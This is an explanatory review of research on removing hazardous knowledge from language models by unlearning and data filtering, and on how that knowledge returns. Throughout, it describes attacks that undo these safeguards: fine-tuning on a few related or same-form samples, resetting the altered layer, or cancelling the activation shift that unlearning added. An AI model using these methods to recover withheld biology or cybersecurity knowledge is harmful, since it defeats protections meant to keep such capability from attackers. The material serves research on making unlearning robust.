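# How Knowledge Removed from AI Models Returns Through Fine-Tuning and Context

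## Removing knowledge and measuring its return

A large language model learns facts and skills from its training text, including some that its developers would rather it did not have, such as how to work with dangerous viruses or where a private person lives. The two main remedies are unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge, and data filtering, which removes material from the training data so that the model never learns from it. Both aim to do more than make the model refuse, because a model that only refuses still has the knowledge, and a cleverly worded prompt, or jailbreak, can draw it out. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on filtering by the research group EleutherAI, argues that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is little help to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses.

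Removed knowledge can come back. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. On four-choice questions, where blind guessing earns 25%, its biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and its security score from 42.9% to 24.9%. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took an unlearned Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released and trained it for a few passes over several hundred of the questions. The model regained most of its lost accuracy on other questions, which were not in the training set.

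A developer might also want a system to lack knowledge of how firms, markets and governments work and who runs them, on the theory that this would make it worse at gaining money or influence against its operators' wishes. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, an essay summarising Deeb and Roger's work, contains a related argument about facts that could help an early, very capable AI take over.

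### Weights, training and context

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what text it produces. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the long first phase, the model predicts the next token in a large body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of data. Each adjustment of the weights is called a step.

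In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They later attacked these models by fine-tuning them. Each step used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or at most about 33,000 tokens, and some 10,000 steps covered 305 million. This attack was long by the standards of this research, but it used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining and took 17 hours on two graphics processors.

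Context is the text a model reads while answering, such as the question, a pasted document, or web search results. Reading it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model is the same as before once the text is removed.

### Filtering and unlearning

Filtering has to happen before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues first ran a keyword search, using terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and were kept. In one version of the pipeline, a small classifier then read the flagged documents and decided which to drop. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Screening used less than 1% of the computation that training did, but a developer who discovers after pretraining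 that the filter missed something must either repeat the pretraining or turn to unlearning.

Unlearning starts with a trained model and a forget set, the material to be removed. Most methods also use a retain set of ordinary text to protect everything else the model has learned. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), defines the ideal result as a model whose outputs match those of one retrained without the forget set. Three families of methods recur in the experiments.

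**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training, lowering the probability of each text in the forget set instead of raising it. Because a text can always become less probable, the method keeps lowering its probability long after the model has stopped producing it, and the model may collapse into gibberish. A common variant, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set.

**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** makes the push fade. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) derives it from preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers; NPO keeps only the worse ones. Its loss is

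$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log r\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where σ is the logistic function, β is a setting, and r is the probability of the unwanted answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original. Differentiating shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with strength 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and the two methods push equally hard. With β set to 1, once the answer has become a hundred times less likely, NPO pushes with about 2% of the original force.

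**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** targets a model's internal processing rather than its answers. Each layer of a model turns the text it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations. RMU trains the model so that, at a chosen layer, forget-set text produces activations close to a fixed random vector, while retain-set text produces the same activations as before. In effect, later layers receive noise whenever the forbidden topic comes up. Li and colleagues also describe a version called CUT, which replaces the random vector with a direction computed from the difference between prompts that call the model a novice and prompts that call it an expert. The Zephyr scores above come from CUT.

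Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge and RMU as an attempt to suppress it. These labels describe what the methods' designers intended, and no theory guarantees that gradient ascent removes any knowledge.

### The WMDP and TOFU benchmarks

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), from which the Zephyr questions came, consists of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, written by experts at a cost of more than $200,000. Because a public list of dangerous facts would be dangerous, the questions cover related knowledge, namely precursors and components of the hazardous material. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) puts the released set at 3,668. The forget set is a separate body of documents, including biology papers and text from GitHub, so a method has to remove a topic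 without seeing the test questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses WMDP to test a new method.

Researchers usually report a WMDP score alongside a score on MMLU, a broad test of 57 subjects, to show that the model has kept its general knowledge. The MMLU average can hide large losses in individual subjects. Zephyr's average fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply.

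TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is built for privacy cases. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the model cannot have learned about them from any other text. It also takes little compute to train a second model without the forgotten authors, which serves as the standard of comparison. Maini and colleagues measure how much probability each model gives to false answers relative to a reworded true one, and test whether the unlearned model can be told apart from the second. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the field's de facto testbed.

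TOFU offers more control but may be less realistic, because its facts are added to the model by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that such knowledge is stored more superficially than knowledge from pretraining, so success in erasing it would overstate how well an unlearning method works.

### Where multiple-choice scores mislead

A model can score well on WMDP without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer earns 46% on WMDP-Bio, while random guessing among the four options would earn about 25%. A filtered model that scores 40% may therefore have learned test-taking shortcuts rather than anything about viruses. The researchers built two stricter question sets. One keeps 868 questions after dropping those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and never shows the options together. Instead,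 the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer by itself, corrected for length.

For unlearning, the more serious error is for a test to miss knowledge that the model still has. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly released models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. According to a Chinese press account of the work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some models scored close to 25%, the level expected from guessing, when asked to pick a letter. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts themselves, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct one first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues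 (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, report a similar gap in a Microsoft Research study, where models that passed standard tests of forgetting gave different results once the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts.

A score may also rise after fine-tuning because the model has regained general ability rather than the removed knowledge. Aggressive unlearning can damage a model so badly that it fails at everything, and a little training may get it working again. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a case in which fine-tuning partly repaired a collapsed model without restoring the targeted knowledge. A sensible check is whether the score on unrelated subjects also rose.

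### Three kinds of return

People say knowledge has "returned" in three quite different situations. Suppose a Ms Okafor heads a country's port authority, and a developer does not want a model to know this.

In relearning, the model learned Okafor's name before unlearning, and the name is still in its weights. When someone fine-tunes the model on the heads of other agencies, it starts naming Okafor again, even if the person doing the fine-tuning doesn't know who runs the port.

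In acquisition, the model never learned the name because a filter removed every document that mentioned it. It learns the name when someone fine-tunes it on the authority's staff list. It may learn fast, since it has already learned English and what a port authority is. The same can happen with skills. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found that chess models with no training in how to answer a check learned to do so from a small fraction of the data that an untrained model needed.

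The remaining possibility involves no training. A user pastes the staff list into the prompt, and the model reads the name from it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked each one twice, once alone and once as an open-book test, with a passage containing the answer in the context.

Acquisition and use in context both require someone who already has the withheld material. Relearning requires only related material, so a model with hidden knowledge can itself leak what was withheld.

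### The measures

The simplest measure is the **share of lost accuracy recovered**, which is the accuracy regained divided by the accuracy lost to unlearning. Suppose a model scores 65% before unlearning, 25% after it, and 55% after fine-tuning. It lost 40 points and regained 30, so the share is 75%.

Deeb and Roger define "recovery rate" differently, as the unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. If the unlearned model reaches 55% and the original would have reached 66%, the recovery rate is 55/66, or 83%. A model still guessing at 25% would have a recovery rate of 38% rather than zero, which matters when interpreting their headline figure of 88%.

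**Accuracy on held-out facts** shows whether fine-tuning recovered old knowledge or taught new knowledge. Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. If unlearning has truly removed whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, the weights should look no different from those of a model trained in a world where the other year was correct. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) between the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the answer, Y, is zero. Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, so they approximate it. They collect facts that give no clue to one another, apply unlearning to all of them, fine-tune on 628 and test on the other 157. Because the 628 facts don't help the model guess the 157, any accuracy above chance must come from knowledge that was already in the weights before fine-tuning.

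In an invented example, a model has undergone unlearning to remove the names of the heads of 1,000 agencies. A researcher fine-tunes it on 800 of the names and asks four-choice questions about the other 200. It answers 130 correctly, or 65%. A second model, which never learned any of the names, gets the same fine-tuning and answers 52 correctly, close to the 50 expected from guessing. The gap of 78 answers is evidence that the first model still stored the names after unlearning. The second model is needed because fine-tuning can teach test-taking tricks that raise the score. Deeb and Roger ran such a control with random birthdays, and a model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2%.

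A low score with this method does not prove that the knowledge is gone, since a different attack might recover it. The method also does not suit skills such as programming, where learning from any set of examples helps a model with the others.

**Acquisition cost** covers that gap for filtered models. Marosi and Antal count the tokens a model needs to reach a set level of skill once the withheld training signal returns, then divide by the tokens a model of the same size needs to reach that level from random initial weights. For example, suppose developers filtered everything about company accounts out of a model's training data. If the model needs 10 million tokens of accounting text to answer 60% of questions about balance sheets correctly, and an untrained model needs 2 billion tokens of general training data, the acquisition cost is 0.5%. Other researchers divide by the total number of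 pretraining tokens, which is usually larger, so the same amount of data looks like a smaller share.

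## Relearning after unlearning

After a developer removes a topic from a model, someone may well fine-tune the model again. A company might adapt it to its own documents through a paid service, and if the weights are public, anyone can train it on anything. Whether the removed knowledge comes back depends largely on what the new data has in common with the forget set. Training on other facts from the forget set restores most of it, and in one well-known experiment, training on ten ordinary texts from the same field did too. In a 2026 experiment, training on Wikipedia articles about other subjects did not have this effect. The cases in between are harder to judge, partly because researchers use the word "unrelated" for different kinds of text.

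### Training on some removed facts and testing on others

The simplest test of relearning is to fine-tune a model on the forget set until it answers correctly again, but this cannot distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning. Deeb and Roger's test uses held-out facts to distinguish the two, and it has become the reference point for later work.

Most of their experiments use Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and four sets of facts. One set covers the years of major twentieth-century events, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain. Another contains 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, because the researchers dropped those that test a skill and those that closely resemble one another. A third pairs invented names with random years of birth. The model could not have learned these pairs in pretraining, so the researchers first taught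 them to it by fine-tuning.

The remaining set comes from MMLU. Deeb and Roger sorted its subjects into ten groups that share little information, and used five as the forget set and five as the retain set. After unlearning the forget set, they fine-tuned the model on questions from four of its groups and tested it on the fifth. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from this experiment in which the model regained its knowledge of business after training on subjects such as chemistry. Chemistry questions teach nothing about business, and the link between the two subjects is that the researchers had unlearned both.

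The procedure was the same for every set. GPT-4o rewrote each question as plain statements. The researchers applied unlearning to the statements but fine-tuned and tested with four-choice questions, so a method got no credit for suppressing a single format. They tried gradient difference, RMU, and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. For the attack, they fine-tuned the model for six passes over 628 questions at each of six learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. They kept the best score on the 157 held-out questions and averaged over two choices of held-out set.

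Keeping the best of 36 scores makes the attack look more effective than it is, but probably not by much, because the same attack scored only about six points above guessing in the control on unseen birthdays.

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on all three sets of knowledge from pretraining. Part of that figure comes from correct guesses. If the original model scored 66%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 58%, which is about four fifths of the way from the score expected from guessing to the original score. Even by this stricter measure, most of the knowledge was still there.

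To check whether the methods failed because they also had to protect the model's other knowledge, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on retained material dropped to 25%. Fine-tuning still brought the dates back, even though the model was badly damaged.

### Why invented facts flatter unlearning

Gradient difference and training on wrong answers, which had failed on facts from pretraining, appeared to work on the birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. The recovery rate for both methods was below 35%. Since the original model cannot score above 100%, these unlearned models must have scored below 35%, not far from the 25% expected from guessing. RMU again hid the birthdays without removing them.

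Because of this result, Deeb and Roger suspect that models store knowledge from fine-tuning only superficially. If they are right, an experiment that inserts facts by fine-tuning and then removes them mostly shows that a recent change can be undone, and doesn't show that a developer could remove something the model learned from thousands of web pages.

The attack might also have failed because it is bad at recovering birthdays. The researchers tested this by building a model in which the birthdays were certain to remain. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the model's layers, reaching 98% accuracy, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays stayed at 82%. Fine-tuning quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%. This shows that the attack can recover hidden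 birthdays, so its failure in the ordinary experiment is decent evidence that gradient difference had erased most of the birthdays.

The result is fragile, though. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names accidentally had more than one birthday, and the attack recovered the information. After a reviewer's question led the researchers to find and replace the duplicates, the attack mostly stopped working. They also tested only one dataset of this kind. Still, the result is a reason for caution about success on TOFU.

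### Loosely related text

An attacker who already has several hundred of the removed facts has an unusual advantage. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether harmless public information would be enough to restore the knowledge. They picked 15 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 write at least 800 words of general background on the things each question mentions. A second pass removed any text that gave away an answer. They then fine-tuned unlearned models on the remaining text for one or two epochs.

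The test used 70 WMDP questions with the answer options removed, and a language model graded the written answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B scored 5.92 before unlearning. One series of runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, for unlearning. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 1.67, gradient difference to 1.09 and NPO to 1.00. After fine-tuning on the background text, the three models scored 5.20, 5.20 and 5.08.

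These grades need some care. The grader rewards relevance, and a model after gradient ascent often produces broken text, so any training that restores normal sentences will raise the grade. Multiple-choice accuracy is less open to this objection. Hu and colleagues measured it for a model unlearned with gradient ascent, using different kinds of fine-tuning text:

| Text used for fine-tuning | WMDP accuracy |
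|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| Relevant background, in German | 43.8% |
| Relevant background, in English | 47.8% |

Training on gibberish left the model at chance, so training alone had no effect. Training on background text about the relevant subject raised its score by about 23 points when the text was in English and about 19 when it was in German, even though the questions were in English.

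The same researchers used TOFU to rule out the possibility that the new data was teaching the answers. They applied gradient ascent to Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, to remove ten of the fictitious authors. They then fine-tuned the model on data that named one book by each author and tested whether it could name the others. After 30 steps, it succeeded in 40% of cases. A copy of Phi-1.5 that had never learned about the authors succeeded in none after the same fine-tuning.

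With more training, the success rate dropped to 20% by 60 steps, as the model began to imitate the book titles in the new data. Something similar happened when the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on the Harry Potter novels, made it forget them, and then fine-tuned it on excerpts without any sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". In one example, the model correctly named Hermione Granger after 400 steps but named a different character after 1,600. A developer who tests for relearning only once, late in fine-tuning, could therefore conclude that the knowledge is gone when it had returned and then been overwritten.

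The success of relearning also depends on how much unlearning came before it. The success rate exceeded 70% on both TOFU and Harry Potter after light unlearning, and it fell with more unlearning steps.

A small artificial experiment suggests that unlearned facts return more readily if the training data repeated them more often. Hu and colleagues had Llama 2 7B memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared as a pair, before unlearning the lists. They then fine-tuned the model on text that stopped at "Anthony", so "Mark" never followed. When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the model produced it in every test after 17 steps. The figure was 23% with three repetitions and zero with one. In the earlier port authority example, this would mean that Ms Okafor's name returns more readily if the training data often mentioned her and the authority together. However,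 the experiment used only one pair, and real text is messier than lists of names.

### Ten samples from the same field

The background text in these experiments was written with particular test questions in mind. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) dropped that requirement in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They worked with three versions of Zephyr-7B: the public RMU model, one they had unlearned with NPO, and one trained only to refuse hazardous questions. The third, included for comparison, was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard safety training method. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions.

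| WMDP-Bio accuracy | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After 5 samples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After 10 samples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Share of lost accuracy recovered with the 10 samples | 92% | 66% | 80% |

Training on ten samples for three epochs, with one sample per step, took only 30 steps and at most 31,000 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used slightly more tokens than that in a single step of their attack on filtered models. MMLU scores changed by less than two points, so better general ability does not explain the gain on WMDP. With 1,000 samples, all three models recovered fully.

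Łucki and colleagues describe the ten samples as unrelated information, a phrase that has been widely repeated. The phrase is accurate about the facts in the samples, because the retain set excludes the papers in the forget set, but the samples are still about biology. For the RMU model, the researchers presented each sample as the reply to a request for a biology research article. For the other two models, they turned the material into four-choice biology questions, the same format as the test. A model that has learned to refuse such questions, or to avoid the right answer, gets direct practice in answering them.

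Developers turned to unlearning because refusal training is easy to undo. Perhaps the more uncomfortable finding is that RMU was undone even faster. NPO was the hardest of the three to undo, but it also did more harm than RMU, lowering the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

### Training only on retained data

An even milder form of fine-tuning uses only data that the developer meant the model to keep. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied it in image classifiers. The researchers made the classifiers unlearn individual training images. Accuracy on those images fell to around 50%, the same as for a classifier retrained from scratch without them, so by this measure the unlearning had worked perfectly.

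The two kinds of classifier looked alike until they were fine-tuned on the retain set alone. The unlearned classifiers then reached nearly 100% accuracy on the forgotten images, across a wide variety of unlearning methods, while the retrained one stayed at 50%.

This is probably the cleanest evidence that unlearning can leave knowledge in place, since the fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten examples and the comparison model shows how a model without that knowledge behaves. It is less certain that the result carries over to language models, because a photograph's label is much narrower than a body of knowledge about biology or government, and a language model's retain set is usually a small sample of what it knows.

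### Shared topic or shared sentence form

The results so far suggest that models recover more unlearned knowledge when the fine-tuning text is closer to the unlearned topic. BLUR, a later benchmark from Hu's group, builds on this idea by sorting fine-tuning text into high, medium and low relevance. Recovery was strongest with high-relevance text and weakest with low-relevance text. For Harry Potter, the three levels are descriptions of the characters, general text about wizards and magic, and "lorem ipsum" filler.

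Yoon and colleagues found a flaw in the comparison. BLUR trained each model for one pass through its data, and because the sets differed in size, some models received more training steps than others. Yoon and colleagues reran the experiments with equal numbers of steps (9 for WMDP, 30 for Harry Potter, and 4 for RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge), scored the model at every step, and kept the best result. Most of the advantage of the highly relevant text disappeared. The medium set often did almost as well, and so did the filler for Harry Potter.

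Their own explanation is that the form of the sentences matters more than the subject. To measure form, they count the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one sentence into another, d(s₁, s₂), and compute

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

where |s| is the length of a sentence in characters. "Who heads the port authority?" and "Who heads the rail authority?" differ in 4 of 29 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 4/29, or 0.86. A value of 1 means that the sentences are identical.

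The main experiment uses TOFU and a Llama 2 7B chat model. The researchers unlearned ten authors and tested whether the model could still give an author's full name when asked, for example, about someone born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions asking for full names in the same wording as the test, but about authors the model was meant to remember. Average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

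The set with the same wording restored more names under all three unlearning methods the researchers tried. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, name questions about other people restored the missing names within a few steps of fine-tuning. Questions about the forgotten authors restored none, however long the fine-tuning continued, even though those questions contain the authors' names. Fine-tuning included the name "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", for instance, and the model still could not supply it when asked.

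Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the standard opening that answers to the name questions share, such as "The full name of the author is". The unlearning methods suppressed that opening more than the names themselves. Fine-tuning on answers of the same form restores the opening, and the name follows. In the port-authority example, a table of who runs other public bodies could therefore be riskier than a long article about the port. A fine-tuning service that screens customers' data for forbidden topics would let the table through.

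This explanation is convincing for this experiment but weaker as a general rule. The name questions follow a rigid template, which makes form unusually important. On the three BLUR benchmarks, average similarity ranges only from 0.18 to 0.23, and such small differences seem too small to explain much. The German text in Hu's experiment shares very little spelling with the English test questions, yet it restored nearly as much as the English text did.

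The result for filler also depends on the measure. The rerun of BLUR scored answers by ROUGE-L, which counts how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with the original model's answer. A model that starts writing ordinary sentences instead of gibberish can score higher without recovering any facts. Hu and colleagues used gibberish as the filler on WMDP, counted correct choices, and found no recovery.

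### Text from outside the field

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the clearest negative result in *Beyond forgetting*, a study of close relatives of RMU. Some of these methods push the model's activations towards a direction that represents a concept, such as truthfulness or refusal, rather than towards a random vector. The researchers unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material together in Zephyr-7B, then repeated the fine-tuning attack of Łucki and colleagues with the same main settings and 5 to 1,000 samples.

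A small number of samples from the forget set or from general biology fully restored the knowledge, but articles from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia pages, did not. Łucki and colleagues had called the same kind of general biology data unrelated, while Dang and colleagues call it "forget-relevant" and keep the word "irrelevant" for WikiText. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers therefore comes from their labels, since both find that ordinary text from the field is enough to restore the knowledge.

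A shared field cannot fully explain the recovery, however, because knowledge also came back across fields. In the version with a random vector, the biology score was 63.9% before unlearning and 26.8% after it. Five samples from the cybersecurity forget set raised it to 58.1%, almost as high as the 59.0% reached with five biology samples. The effect was smaller in the opposite direction. Five biology samples raised the cybersecurity score from 25.3% to 33.6%, compared with 43.3% before unlearning. The cybersecurity samples were GitHub pages that contain no biology, but the researchers had unlearned the two subjects at the same time, as Deeb and Roger had with business and chemistry.

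Whether unlearning disturbed the model's handling of the new text may therefore be a better predictor than topic. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports relevant measurements of perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to a text. In Llama 3.1 8B, RMU multiplied perplexity by about 10,000 on the forget set and by about 100 on neighbouring text that the model was supposed to keep, but did not change it on WikiText.

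If the same holds for Zephyr, fine-tuning on general biology papers has a large error to correct, and the correction seems to spread to the forget set. Fine-tuning on WikiText would have almost nothing to correct, because both Dang's models and the RMU model that Łucki attacked had used WikiText as retained text during unlearning, which trained them to process it exactly as before.

This explanation combines measurements from different models, and some results fit it poorly. Siddiqui's classifiers relearned their forgotten images from retained data, on which they should have had little left to correct. Filler text also restored knowledge of Harry Potter, which fits poorly too, though gradient ascent may explain it. In the TRIAGE experiments, gradient ascent raised perplexity on WikiText about a thousandfold, so almost any text could have repaired some of the damage. A direct test would be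 to unlearn the same material twice, once with WikiText as the retain set and once with general biology, and then fine-tune each model on both. If the explanation is right, each model should recover less of the material when fine-tuned on the text that served as its retain set.

### When a recovery score misleads

A model can score well after fine-tuning without being able to use the knowledge. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU version of Zephyr on their background text. Unlearning had lowered its multiple-choice accuracy from 51.8% to 30.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to 48.1%, recovering 83% of the loss. The grade for written answers had fallen from 5.92 to 1.89 and rose only to 2.24, recovering 9% of the loss. Most of the written answers were a single token repeated.

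The model could evidently pick out correct answers that it could not write. An attacker who wants instructions would get little from it in that state. But the protection was weak. After the layer that RMU had altered was set to zero and the model was fine-tuned again, the grade for written answers reached 4.84 and multiple-choice accuracy reached 40.3%. This version of the attack requires knowing which layer to reset.

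Low scores can mislead too. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* applied one relearning attack to eleven unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and recorded how much accuracy each regained, averaged over WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions:

| State after unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Changed but still working | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
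| Broadly damaged | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0 to 1.2 points |

The last column alone is misleading for the methods in the top and bottom rows, which appear the most resistant there. ATU, RSV and Obliviate barely lowered the WMDP scores, so there was little to regain. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU+FILA ruined the model, and the attack was too small to repair it.

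The middle row contains the methods that a developer might deploy, and recovery for these could be close to complete. RMU regained 27.4 points. The damaged models had lost between 55% and 59% of their accuracy and were at the level of guessing, which puts the original score at roughly 56% to 61%. RMU had lost 48% of that score, or 27 to 30 points, so the attack restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Adaptive-RMU, a variant that adjusts the strength of the disturbance, regained 30.2 points of a slightly larger loss. A small gain in this group does not necessarily indicate resistance. DPO, for example, had lowered accuracy by only 9%, so there was little to regain.

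An unlearned model that works well and regains nothing from fine-tuning may still hold the removed knowledge. In the experiments of Dang and colleagues, the version that pushed activations towards truthfulness scored 29.7% on biology after unlearning. Fine-tuning on five samples from the forget set lowered that score to 25.3% and MMLU from 54.9% to 47.4%, which suggests that the fine-tuning itself did harm. When the researchers instead left the weights unchanged and cancelled the direction that unlearning had added to the model's activations, biology accuracy rose to 62.8%, about one point below the original.

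## Why unlearned knowledge survives

Most unlearning methods train a model until it is unlikely to give a particular answer. This training can erase the fact, but it can also leave the fact in place and block it from reaching the output. Blocking usually takes a smaller change to the weights, and a little fine-tuning can reverse it.

### A hidden answer in numbers

Suppose a model must answer "Who heads the port authority?" It gives each candidate answer a score s and a probability proportional to e^s. Its stored knowledge of the authority gives "Okafor" a score of 6, while three wrong names score 2 each and "I'm not sure" scores 1.

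If a developer trains a model to unlearn who heads each of 1,000 agencies, the training could weaken 1,000 separate associations between agencies and people. It could instead teach the model a single offset that adds 9 to the score of "I'm not sure" whenever someone asks who heads an agency. This offset would make every name improbable while leaving all 1,000 associations unchanged.

| State of the model | Score of "Okafor" | Score of each wrong name | Score of "I'm not sure" | Probability of "Okafor" |
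|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 6 | 2 | 1 | 94% |
| After unlearning | 6 | 2 | 10 | 2% |
| After ten steps of fine-tuning on other agencies | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 80% |
| Never learned the name | 2 | 2 | 1 | 23% |

Someone then fine-tunes the unlearned model on the names of other agencies' heads. Each example makes a name more probable and "I'm not sure" less probable, which lowers the same offset. The offset falls from 9 to 3.4 in ten steps if the other agencies have the same scores, only the offset changes, and each step reduces it by the current probability of "I'm not sure", as gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 would. Okafor's probability climbs back to 80%, although her name never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

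This fine-tuning cannot uncover Okafor's name in a model that never learned it. Such a model scores her name no higher than the wrong names, so even without an offset it picks hers only 23% of the time.

### Two ways unlearned models hide answers

A real model has billions of weights and no labelled offset, so researchers have to search for what blocks the knowledge. They can look at the neurons, the small units inside each layer. A neuron computes a single number from the model's current activations, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to a running total. The end of the network turns this total into scores for the next token, so a neuron can raise or lower the scores of particular words. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that raises the score of "John" in questions about both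 the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

Facts depend on many neurons. According to 凤凰网, deleting a fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts researchers tested. When they intervened on the neurons behind the answer that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. A model that lacks a fact behaves in roughly the same way, falling back on a guess that fits the rest of its knowledge.

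In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in 23 publicly released unlearned models with the same neurons before unlearning. Fourteen of these models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had once answered correctly. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, and ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that in several of them, setting a few dozen back to their earlier state returned some suppressed answers to first place. This shows that the change hiding an answer can be very small, though the method doesn't help an attacker, who would already need the original model to copy neurons from it.

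The researchers found two main patterns. In one, text about computer security shifts the model's activations in a common direction, so the later layers receive scrambled input. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger, here the topic, sets off. The methods that look most successful on ordinary multiple-choice tests show this pattern. When the researchers subtracted only the common shift for two of these methods, K-FADE and CUT, the right answer ranked first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%. Dang's group had obtained a similar recovery in Zephyr by cancelling the direction that unlearning had added.

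In the other pattern, the model seems to reach the right answer partway through its layers and then lose it close to the output. The press account lists four methods that work this way: gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified NPO), and TAR. Neurons that were already active on every kind of text now fire 3 to 50 times as strongly, or hundreds of times as strongly with TAR. This interference affects all text, which may be why gradient ascent so badly damaged the model's performance on ordinary Wikipedia articles in the TRIAGE experiments.

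TAR's designers built it to withstand fine-tuning by simulating an attacker's training during unlearning. Yet a model can apparently become harder to retrain and still contain the answers.

These findings are also limited because ranking the right answer first is easier than writing it unprompted. The nine models that failed this test may have lost the knowledge, or they may retain it in a way the test does not detect.

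### Why training disturbs more than the target fact

The neuron study shows where the blocking occurs in finished models, but not why training produces it. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) offers an explanation using the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". Training can make "Paris" less probable by breaking the link between France and Paris, but also by damaging the model's grasp of "capital" or its expectation that a name follows "is". The training objective does not favour the specific change over the general ones.

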